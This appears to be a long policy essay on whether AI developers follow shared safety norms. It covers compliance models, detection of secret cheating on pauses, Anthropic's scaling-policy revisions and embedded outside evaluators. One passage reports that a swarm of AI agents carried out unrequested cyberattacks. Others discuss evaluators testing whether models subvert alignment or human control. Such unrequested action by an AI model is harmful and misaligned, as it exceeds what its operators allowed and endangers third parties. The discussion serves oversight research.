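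Suppose every AI developer would test each new model for 10 days without any rule. A norm requiring 12 days would add 2 days of testing if every developer complied. A norm requiring 60 days would add 25 days on average if only half complied and the rest stayed at 10. The second norm has half the compliance rate but more than twelve times the effect. The compliance scores for the White House commitments likewise may not reflect how much the commitments changed what developers did.

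Some researchers have tried to measure whether treaties change behaviour. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons reported that countries which had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments were less likely to impose such restrictions, even after allowing for economic conditions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of this difference came from which countries chose to accept the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared more closely matched countries and still found an effect. Correcting for who joined also changed the estimates in the similar dispute over Responsible Care.

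Another reply is that a shallow agreement can be a first step. Countries made the Montreal Protocol's targets much stricter as the science and the substitutes improved. But the protocol also had trade restrictions from the start, so it doesn't contradict the claim that deep agreements need enforcement. For AI, this suggests that a modest code is more promising if it has a procedure for tightening the rules and some penalty that can increase as they get stricter.

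Chayes and Chayes's argument still applies to some breaches. Several disputes over AI companies' safety frameworks have been about wording, and a clearer rule could settle those without a fine. A clearer rule would help less with a promise to pause, because a developer can understand the promise and still prefer to abandon it.

### Features of the arrangements that worked

The Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists three features of effective programmes: pressure from governments or campaign groups, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules. The cases here suggest that the first matters most. The regulator and the insurer backed INPO, the Montreal Protocol had trade restrictions, and biologists depended on public grants. Responsible Care added outside checks in 2005, but researchers found no improvement from them.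 Inspections are useful mainly when they measure the right thing and a bad result has consequences for the company.

Restraint was also easier when compliance paid for itself or required little sacrifice, as with chemical accidents and the narrow pause in biology, and when participants weren't competing hard. Frontier AI has few companies, which should help, but they compete intensely, and a waiting period or a cap on computing power would be expensive to follow. Incident reports and outside testing are closer to the arrangements that worked.

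There are only four main cases, and each combines several features. INPO had peer inspectors, rankings, insurance discounts, a regulator and limited competition, so we can't tell from its record which of these an AI code could do without. The cases are also far from a random sample. Nash notes that US trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considered unsafe or untrustworthy. People remember Asilomar because the pause held, and studies of treaty compliance leave out the treaties that governments refused to sign. The share of successes among famous cases is therefore a poor estimate of a new norm's chance of success.

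AI codes could produce better evidence than most of these cases did, but only with some planning. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to adopt a programme at the same time, leaving no companies outside it for comparison. If all frontier developers accept embedded evaluators in the same month, researchers will face the same problem they had with INPO. Recording each developer's practices and incidents for a year beforehand, or starting with some developers earlier than others, would let researchers tell whether the norm changed anything.

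## How can norms be compared when adoption cannot be predicted?

Until AI codes have longer track records, anyone comparing norms has to guess how many developers will follow each one. They can use simple arithmetic to combine guesses about individual companies into an estimate of coverage. Because the guesses are weak, it also helps to check how much the choice between norms depends on them, and whether another option would depend on them less.

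### From adoption to coverage

To estimate coverage, multiply each developer's chance of adopting a norm by its chance of complying afterwards, weight the result by the developer's share of frontier development, and add up the results:

**Expected coverage = Σ (share × chance of adoption × chance of compliance after adoption)**

In an invented example, five equal developers each have a 0.9 chance of adopting a norm and a 0.6 chance of complying if they adopt it. Each then has a 0.54 chance of following the norm, so expected coverage is 54%.

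Weighting developers by their share of frontier development matters when they differ in both size and likelihood of following a norm. Suppose the largest has 40% of frontier development and a 0.3 chance of following the norm, while four others have 15% each and a 0.6 chance. The average chance is 54% if every company counts equally, but the expected share of development covered by the norm is 48%. There is no agreed way to measure these shares, and computing power, revenue and the quality of a company's best model would all give different figures.

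### Whether developers move together

Expected coverage can be 54% in very different situations. If the five equal developers decide independently, the chance that all of them follow the norm is 0.54⁵, or about 5%. If either all of them follow it or none does, the chance is 54%.

On average, a proportional norm delivers 54% of its benefit whether the five developers act independently or move together. A strict weakest-link norm delivers only 5% if they act independently and 54% if they move together, so correlation between developers matters most for weakest-link norms. Correlation makes best-shot norms, where one contributor is enough, somewhat less effective, because it lowers the chance that at least one developer follows the norm from 98% to 54%.

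Linking the developers' decisions to sign raises the chance of full compliance much less than linking their decisions to comply. If the five developers all sign or all refuse, but each signatory decides separately whether to comply, the chance that all five comply is 0.9 × 0.6⁵, or 7%. If they decide separately whether to sign, but the signatories all comply or all cheat, the chance is 0.9⁵ × 0.6, or 35%. A joint signing ceremony therefore does little for a weakest-link norm unless something also makes each company's compliance depend on the others'.

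Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the six companies adopted the accord together, which is some evidence that adoption is correlated. The six are due to have hired outside auditors by 31 December 2026, which will be an early test of whether compliance is correlated too. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. But hiring an auditor is cheap, so even if all six do it, that would be little evidence about compliance with a waiting period.

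Theory gives a further reason to expect correlation. At the middling risks where Fudenberg and Koh found both racing and pacing stable, knowing what one firm does helps to predict what the other will do. In other games, one company's restraint makes racing more attractive to its rival, so the chance that all five comply could be even lower than 5%. Someone unsure whether the developers would move together or act independently can give each case a 50% chance, which makes the chance that all five comply about 29%.

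### Where the probabilities come from

Past conduct is the most direct source for estimating whether developers will keep a promise. Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories published a safety framework, which suggests a probability of about 0.6 for a promise that is visible and fairly easy to keep. For a waiting period, the nearest precedent is the promise to pause, which none of the four developers kept unchanged. Since zero successes in four cases doesn't prove that the chance is zero, a standard correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives one in six. But some of the revised promises depend on what competitors do, so the four cases may be closer to a single observation. The same correction would then give one in three, and the record is not enough to tell which figure is more accurate.

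Forecasters could estimate the chance that a named company will keep a particular rule until a stated date, and anyone could later check whether it did. But their record on AI is mixed, and they would have few similar cases to learn from. A published forecast could also change the outcome, because a company told that its rivals will probably break the rule has more reason to break it first.

A third approach is to work out what each company would gain by breaking the rule. A company that cares only about money complies if

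**cost of complying < chance of detection and punishment × (fine + loss of reputation)**

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to a company that handles personal data in India. Complying costs the company 100 million rupees a year, while a breach that the regulator discovers and punishes costs it 2.5 billion in fines and 1 billion in lost reputation. At a 15% chance of such a breach, the expected loss is 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying. Compliance pays if the chance is above about 3%, so the regulator's ability to find breaches matters more than raising the fine.

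The balance could be very different for an AI developer. Suppose a waiting period costs a company $5 billion and a proven breach would cost it $2 billion. The company gains by cheating even if detection is certain. If a proven breach cost it $20 billion, a chance of detection above 25% would be enough to deter it. These amounts are invented, and the real ones are hard to estimate because nobody knows how much a few months' lead is worth.

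A company may also comply when cheating would benefit it now. In the model from *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), an inspector who finds a violation ends the relationship with the company, so the company may obey to keep the future benefits of that relationship. An AI developer might similarly comply to keep its access to government contracts or shared security information. This motive is weaker if the developer expects a single breakthrough to decide the race, because it then has less to gain from keeping that access.

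The chance of detection is itself uncertain. Monthly inspections that each have a 10% chance of finding a breach have a 61% chance of finding it within nine months, if their results are independent. But a company that wants to cheat will look for a method that inspectors watch less closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore puts the overall chance of detection at roughly that of the least-watched method. If inspectors would catch cheating by four methods 90% of the time and by a fifth 20% of the time, the overall chance is about 20%. This assumes that the fifth method is no more expensive and that nobody spreads small violations across several methods. Larsen and Dean think that without extra safeguards, even their own way of auditing computing power is not robust enough to verify a slowdown.

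Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much detection would deter two countries from secretly breaking a pause. In the paper's illustrative example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1, and a secret advance that the rival never answers 3.2. If the rival discovers the advance in time, the race resumes. Cheating does not pay if the chance of timely discovery is at least

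**(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1) = 32%**

In Gan's example, the level of monitoring that makes cheating unattractive would still let 68% of secret advances succeed, so it is far from enough to stop a country that cheats anyway. Reducing the success rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what the countries would be willing to pay for.

The required monitoring also increases during the pause, because both countries keep acquiring chips and a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier faster. The time the lagging country would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. After about 19 months, adequate monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Even when monitoring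 costs less than the gains from cooperation, mutual racing remains a possible equilibrium.

A single compliance probability may therefore be misleading for a norm that has to last for years. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing agreements by how much the first country to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. An agreement should last longer if it keeps this advantage small or greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe.

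### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Sometimes people cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes, a situation called deep uncertainty. In Gan's calculations, for example, the chance of catastrophe with a two-year pause by both countries depends on when the danger is assumed to end. The chance is 7% if the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, but 79% if each country's AI remains dangerous until that country reaches the milestone itself.

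The norms in the invented example (risk reports, embedded evaluators and a long waiting period) can be compared without probabilities. As before, there are two possible worlds, one where every developer complies with whichever norm people promote and one where only some do, but this time nobody can agree on which is more likely. A choice's regret in a world is how much less it achieves there than the best choice would have.

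| Norm (invented figures) | Value if all comply | Value if some comply | Regret if all comply | Regret if some comply | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reports | 10 | 4 | 50 | 4 | 50 |
| Embedded evaluators | 30 | 8 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Long waiting period | 60 | −10 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The evaluators still have the best worst case, at 8 points, but someone who wants the smallest possible regret should choose the waiting period. The two rules give different answers because the worst-case rule doesn't count missed opportunities. Choosing the evaluators gives up 30 points if everyone would have waited, while choosing the waiting period loses 18 points if only some do.

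Gan's model gives some support to the assumption that a waiting period does harm under partial compliance. In the model, if a rival country keeps racing, a waiting period lowers the chance that the leading country causes a catastrophe but raises the worldwide chance of one. This is because it slows the leader late in the race, when the rival can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability.

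If people could agree on a single probability of universal compliance for all three norms, the waiting period would have the highest expected value whenever that probability was above 0.375. At 0.375, the waiting period and the evaluators each have an expected value of 16.25 points. The earlier threshold was higher, at about 0.41, because it was calculated with the evaluators' chance of universal compliance fixed at 0.5.

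### Testing options in many scenarios

Robust decision making is a method for problems like this, developed at RAND by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper, Steven Bankes and others. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2006), in *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled*, replace the question of what will happen with "Which actions today can best usher in a desirable future?" As Lempert (2019) explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, the computer's job is to stress-test plans, not to improve predictions. In outline, analysts:

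1. list the options, the goals and the things nobody knows;
2. run each option through many combinations of assumptions;
3. look for the conditions that an option's failures have in common;
4. revise the option to deal with those conditions, and test it again.

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* (Drescher, 2026) compares this to preparing for the board game Othello. A player who plans around the opponent's likeliest moves has to improvise as soon as the opponent makes an unlikely one. The player can instead test a general strategy, such as keeping as many moves available as possible, in billions of simulated games. If the strategy does badly in the simulated endgames, the player can still start with it and prepare a different one for the endgame.

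A small version of the method can compare the waiting period with the evaluators. The next table keeps the values for the evaluators at 30 and 8 but varies both values for the waiting period. Each cell shows how likely universal compliance must be for the waiting period to have the higher expected value.

| Waiting period's value if all comply | −30 if some comply | −10 if some comply | 0 if some comply |
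|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 79% | 64% | 44% |
| 60 | 56% | 38% | 21% |
| 120 | 30% | 17% | 8% |

Choosing the waiting period requires the most confidence in full compliance when partial compliance would do serious harm and full compliance would bring only a modest extra benefit. Promoting the waiting period more enthusiastically would not remove that harm, but delaying its start might. Developers could accept evaluators now and begin the waiting period only once all had agreed to it.

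Suppose this combined option is worth 55 points if all developers comply and 8 if only some do. Its largest regret is 5 points, compared with 18 for an immediate waiting period, so it is the best choice under the regret rule. Its worst result is 8 points, the same as for the evaluators alone, but it is also the best choice under the worst-case rule if ties are broken by the results under full compliance. An immediate waiting period would have a higher expected value only if the chance of universal compliance were above about 78%.

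The result assumes that waiting for agreement loses only 5 points. If long negotiations raised that loss above 18 points, an immediate waiting period would again have the smallest maximum regret. If the loss exceeded 30 points, the evaluators alone would be better than the combined option even if everyone complied.

Another danger is that every developer agrees but some secretly break the rule. If there were a one-in-five chance of this in the world of partial compliance, the combined option would average 4.4 points in that world, less than the evaluators alone. The evaluators therefore have to check whether developers are waiting, and the plan has to include a response if they aren't. Requiring unanimous agreement also lets any one developer block the waiting period.

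### Plans that change on a trigger

The combined option is a simple adaptive plan. Such a plan sets out what to do now, which signs to watch, and how strong a sign must be to trigger a change prepared in advance. A fuller version could specify what evidence would lengthen, shorten or end the wait.

Developers need to agree on the limit that triggers a slowdown as well as on what to measure. Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported in December that the two companies agreed on measuring but not on the limit. Without a shared limit, they could see the same evidence of danger and disagree about whether to slow down.

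Mengesha writes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) that the triggers in existing safety frameworks mostly govern decisions inside one company. In a crisis, companies might have to discuss their responses for the first time or act without knowing how others would respond. Some triggers also loosen the rules. Anthropic has noted that a developer could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without those safeguards. This could make developers more likely to weaken their safeguards together, because one company's lapse would permit lapses by the others.

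Mengesha proposes a public registry of planned responses to crises. An authority would describe possible crises, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A company might have to deposit money that it would lose if it failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met. Comparing the plans could reveal in advance that every company was waiting for another to move first. But Mengesha expects companies to resist, because a precise plan reduces their freedom and their bargaining power.

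As Drescher notes, a trigger may also go off only when action is already urgent, because AI companies and governments have reasons to keep important developments secret. A trigger that is too sensitive causes false alarms, which waste money and make people less willing to respond next time.

A deadline that is adequate at first can become inadequate later. In Gan's example, inspectors who take ten months to discover a secret advance are fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year into it. An adaptive plan for a pause would have to require faster detection over time or end the pause earlier.

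In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof prefers adjustable limits to a fixed pause, because nobody knows exactly when extra time will be most useful. A six-month pause that ends before then may only delay the same rapid progress. The proposal combines a cap on computing power for research with a tax that increases as a company approaches the cap. Governments could tighten or relax both as evidence arrived. The cap is aimed at sudden dangers, such as loss of control, and the tax at harms that grow more steadily. But frequent adjustments would give companies more opportunities to lobby and make it harder for developers to plan.

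### Uses in AI policy so far

Researchers have applied parts of robust decision making to AI policy, but none seem to have applied the full method to shared norms for AI developers. In June 2026, Drescher reported finding no computational work of this kind on AI governance and proposed building a model that policy organisations could adapt. *Rebooting AI Governance* had earlier argued for applying methods for deep uncertainty to the field. Mengesha uses the reasoning behind robust decision making but does not run a model.

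*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) comes closer in scale, using generative AI to rewrite and evaluate large numbers of scenarios with little effort. But the evaluations may repeat the AI model's errors about companies and governments.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing out one plausible future in detail and checking at each step whether everyone is still following their own interests. The group tried this on its own plan for the US and China to pause before AI could outperform human programmers. It realised that much of the technology needed to verify the pause did not yet exist, so it added an urgent programme earlier in the scenario to develop it. The group found this missing step without using any probabilities. But it warns that writing a scenario in detail can make it seem more likely than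 it is, and says a policy should also work in other plausible futures.

RAND has used related exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series in which participants respond to an AI crisis that also signals movement toward a particular future. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) sets out six possible national strategies and identifies several "no-regret" steps that could begin a comprehensive strategy. Such steps are easier to agree on, but a search for them will tend to exclude measures like a waiting period, which does well in some futures and badly in others.

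*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares four paths without giving probabilities: an internationally enforced halt, a US national project, light regulation, and a balance in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. It rates the halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium-risk for locking in a bad political order. No other path gets a better rating on any of these four risks.

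That comparison is close to a full-adoption ranking. The ratings assume that countries manage to coordinate, and list the difficulty of doing so separately as a disadvantage. They don't cover what would happen if some countries stopped and others secretly continued. The institute's practical advice is more adaptive. It recommends that countries start building the ability to halt AI development now, and use it when there is enough political will.

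### Objections to doing without probabilities

Whoever chooses the scenarios can influence which norm wins. The two-world example assumes that developers who would all accept evaluators would also all accept a waiting period. One could easily add a middle world in which all developers accept the evaluators but only some wait. In that world the evaluators are worth 30 points and the waiting period −10, so choosing the waiting period brings a regret of 40. The evaluators' largest regret is still 30, so they now beat the waiting period under the regret rule as well.

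Defenders of robust decision making can reply that this is a reason to test many scenarios, including those suggested by a policy's critics. The combined option passes this test. In the middle world the evaluators start work, the waiting period never begins, and the result is 30 points, so the option's largest regret remains 5. But no list of scenarios is complete, and thousands of computer runs can all share the same mistake. Drescher adds that if many organisations adapted one model, anything it left out could mislead them all at once.

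Another weakness of regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the order of the others. Suppose we add to the original three norms a programme of public defences worth 20 points if all developers comply and 25 if only some do. The programme's largest regret is 40, so it doesn't rank first. But adding it raises the waiting period's largest regret from 18 to 35 and leaves the evaluators' at 30, so the evaluators move ahead of the waiting period. Any ranking by regret should therefore include a list of every option compared.

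It is also doubtful that these methods avoid probabilities. Leaving a scenario out has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Reporting that a norm fails in 70% of runs is informative only if the runs are sensibly weighted. Someone who chooses the waiting period over the evaluators because it has less regret acts as if the chance of universal compliance were at least 0.375.

The best reply is that people only have to agree on whether the probability of universal compliance is above the threshold. Someone who puts it at 50% and someone who puts it at 90% can both choose the waiting period over the evaluators. A third person who puts it at 20% will disagree, and no decision rule can settle that dispute. Revising the options may help more. With the combined option available, the people at 20% and 50% would make the same choice, and only the person at 90% would still prefer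 to start the waiting period immediately.

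## Should a developer follow a norm before its rivals do?

A plan can have a waiting period take effect only once every developer agrees to it. Until then, a developer that favours the rule has to decide whether to follow it alone. Anthropic has adopted norms before its rivals several times since 2023, so most of the evidence comes from one company, and much of the commentary comes from its employees.

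### What a developer gains by going first

The first company to follow a rule learns whether the rule is workable. In May 2025 Anthropic activated safeguards that include filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that it could do this at reasonable cost, and that some other companies have since added similar filters. Such a demonstration also helps lawmakers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, has found policymakers much more willing to require what companies already do than what nobody has tried.

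A careful company may attract staff, who then put pressure on its rivals. Amodei thinks this pressure is stronger when the careful company is also the leading one, but admits that taking the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy therefore draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as towards safer practices. Amodei also says that a company can set an example from second place. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who hope to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about such practices. Amodei claims only that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

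### What it risks

A developer that slows down alone may lose both its lead and its influence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. In a commentary on Amodei's September essay, Stephen Downes quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one company would change who is in front without starting the wider public discussion that is missing.

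A developer can evidently make some sacrifices without falling behind. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, defended the company's record in October by saying it had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Anthropic was still at the frontier afterwards. But Amodei chose these examples, and they don't show how much more the company could have given up.

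Going first may also do little to reduce total risk. With a weakest-link norm, such as strict filters against misuse, most of the value of going first comes from persuading rivals to adopt the norm too.

Following a norm early can also give false reassurance. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but does not think the industry can restrain itself, and notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share listing. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. A company with evaluators in its offices may look supervised even though nobody can make it change anything.

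### How much of a lead is worth giving up?

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates the case against stopping alone. Suppose a careful developer believes there is an 80% chance that things will go well if it builds the decisive AI system, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping leaves the world with the 60% chance.

We can use the same figures to judge a norm that puts a developer at a disadvantage without requiring it to stop. Suppose the careful developer has a 50% chance of getting there first, so the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. Following the norm raises the chance of a good outcome if it wins from 80% to 90%, but makes it less likely to win. How far its chance of winning can fall before the overall chance drops below 70% depends on how its rivals react.

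| How rivals react (invented figures) | Chance of a good outcome if a rival wins | Chance of winning the careful developer must keep |
|---|---|---|
| They become more careful | 65% | 20% |
| They don't change | 60% | 33% |
| They hurry to exploit the opening | 55% | 43% |

If rivals become more careful, the norm is worth following as long as the developer's chance of winning, initially 50%, stays above 20%. If rivals hurry, the norm is worth following only if that chance falls by no more than about 7 percentage points. Stopping completely would be worthwhile only if it raised the rivals' figure from 60% to more than 70%.

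In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a rival that sees and believes a developer's commitment to safety becomes more careful. Karnofsky expects the opposite from at least some real companies close behind the frontier, which would treat a unilateral pause as an opportunity, though the model could still be right about other rivals.

The calculation also assumes that the developer is right to think it is more careful than its rivals. Every company in the race can believe this about itself and conclude that it must not fall behind. This is a good reason to let outsiders judge how careful each company is.

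### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a similar framework. The policy consisted of if-then commitments, each tying a capability to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

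Anthropic hoped the policy would make its staff treat safeguards as urgent and would encourage rivals to write similar policies. It also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and that governments would be helping by the time the hardest safeguards were needed.

The first two hopes largely came true. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak without the policy, because the filters needed work from many departments with other priorities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union have since built on the idea.

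Companies had other reasons to adopt frameworks besides Anthropic's example. Karnofsky and METR had developed the idea together and were proposing it to companies in 2023. All twelve companies with frameworks had also signed the Seoul commitments, which called for such frameworks.

Anthropic's other hopes were not met. It found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the studies finished. Governments moved slowly. No company could reach the strictest security level, Level 5 on RAND's scale, without help from national security agencies.

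Anthropic also loosened the requirements as they came closer to applying. In May 2025, the month it activated its level 3 safeguards, it revised the policy so that level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not depend on a few employees stealing a model. That may be correct, but a commitment binds a company only weakly if the company can rewrite it just before having to meet it.

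### What changed in version 3

Version 3 (February 2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table shows three of its four thresholds as they stood in July.

| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its level 3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
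| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply those safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the threat | The same argument for well-funded groups, which probably requires security at about Level 4 |
| Automate AI research, or double the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, central records of AI development, alignment tests and published risk reports | A strong argument that also covers states, the developer's own staff and the AI itself |

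Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for weapons that already exist. The gap between what it recommends and what it commits to is widest for automated research, where it commits to carrying out projects and keeping records but does not promise that these will make the model safe.

According to Williams and Freund, the old promises were always conditional in principle. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. The old policy started from strict safeguards that Anthropic might relax if others were lax, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

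Karnofsky defends the change as an improvement, assuming that governments were unlikely to make every developer slow down. The original idea was never to bring about a voluntary pause. Anthropic's leaders thought that models might cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to meet the matching requirements in time without pausing, possibly for years. That prospect created the pressure to find that models fell short of a threshold. Karnofsky also did not expect a pause to alert the world, because the evidence of danger would still be ambiguous and the company would seem to be raising a false alarm. In Karnofsky's experience, a target motivates people when it is ambitious but achievable, as resistance to jailbreaks was.

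Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge, because the pledge had made it more embarrassing to release a dangerous model and an actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risk seriously. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they came to think that dropping the promise openly was better than leaving in place one it would not honour. They still wanted more unconditional promises that would require little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for safety goals. They also argued that a company which blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's essays later in the year partly address that criticism.

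Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is harsher, saying that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Even if the new policy is better, the episode makes the next unilateral promise less believable, and therefore less likely to change what rivals do.

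Anthropic has revised version 3 of its policy four times. In April, it made explicit that it may pause in circumstances the policy doesn't list, and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted part of a risk report.

The threshold for automated research has also changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set it at the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of progress doubles, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and even faster progress seems likely to follow. It is not crossed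 if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep overall progress steady. The change matters because Anthropic's firmest conditional promises apply only to models above the threshold.

### Embedded evaluators: one pledge and two versions

Embedded evaluators provide a second test of whether rivals follow. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the commitment Amodei made for Anthropic on 12 September 2026 to give outside evaluators lasting access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Elon Musk also quickly endorsed Amodei's essay and that Demis Hassabis endorsed it more cautiously.

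Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to its internal tools. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements. Its details of the two OpenAI pilots come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

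| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Limited by agreed rules | On site, for one agreed review |
| Subject | Anthropic's models and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or human control | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
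| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits of the work | Findings for OpenAI and the public |

OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge.

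A narrow assignment can still be useful. Apollo's team can examine models during training and internal use, which outside testers have rarely been able to do. But a team with a fixed subject and end date cannot easily follow up on unexpected findings or check whether a company is keeping its promises about other parts of its work.

Anthropic's terms have limits too. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that the company could not veto METR's reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose this and to indicate which findings depended on the hidden evidence.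 Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but must trust METR's judgement of it.

### Did OpenAI follow Anthropic?

The timing suggests that Anthropic's pledge influenced OpenAI's, since Altman responded within a day. Mowshowitz also describes OpenAI's pledge as a response to Anthropic's. But OpenAI had other reasons to act.

Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei gave this incident as one of two reasons for writing the September essay. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing only the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo offers embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Still, the incident could have led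 both companies to invite evaluators even if neither had paid attention to the other.

Both companies then signed the White House Accord in late September, which calls for outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling the Accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, doesn't mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic's example may have led to the pledge, and the Accord to the weaker pilot that followed. Alternatively, the pilot may be a first stage because full access takes time to set up.

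What the other signatories do could provide better evidence. If Google, Meta and xAI only hire ordinary auditors, the Accord will be enough to explain that. If they also give outsiders access close to an employee's, Anthropic's example will be a more plausible cause, though the summer's incident could also be the cause.

So far the sequence shows that a rival can copy a promise in a day and take two months to deliver part of it. That is encouraging for a norm that almost no developer followed a year earlier. But the sequence doesn't show that a rival would copy a norm that would delay its progress by months.

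### Slowing down alone

Anthropic took three more steps in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks to the next model's pretraining (the first main stage of training) and a 14-day waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in the general release of new frontier models.

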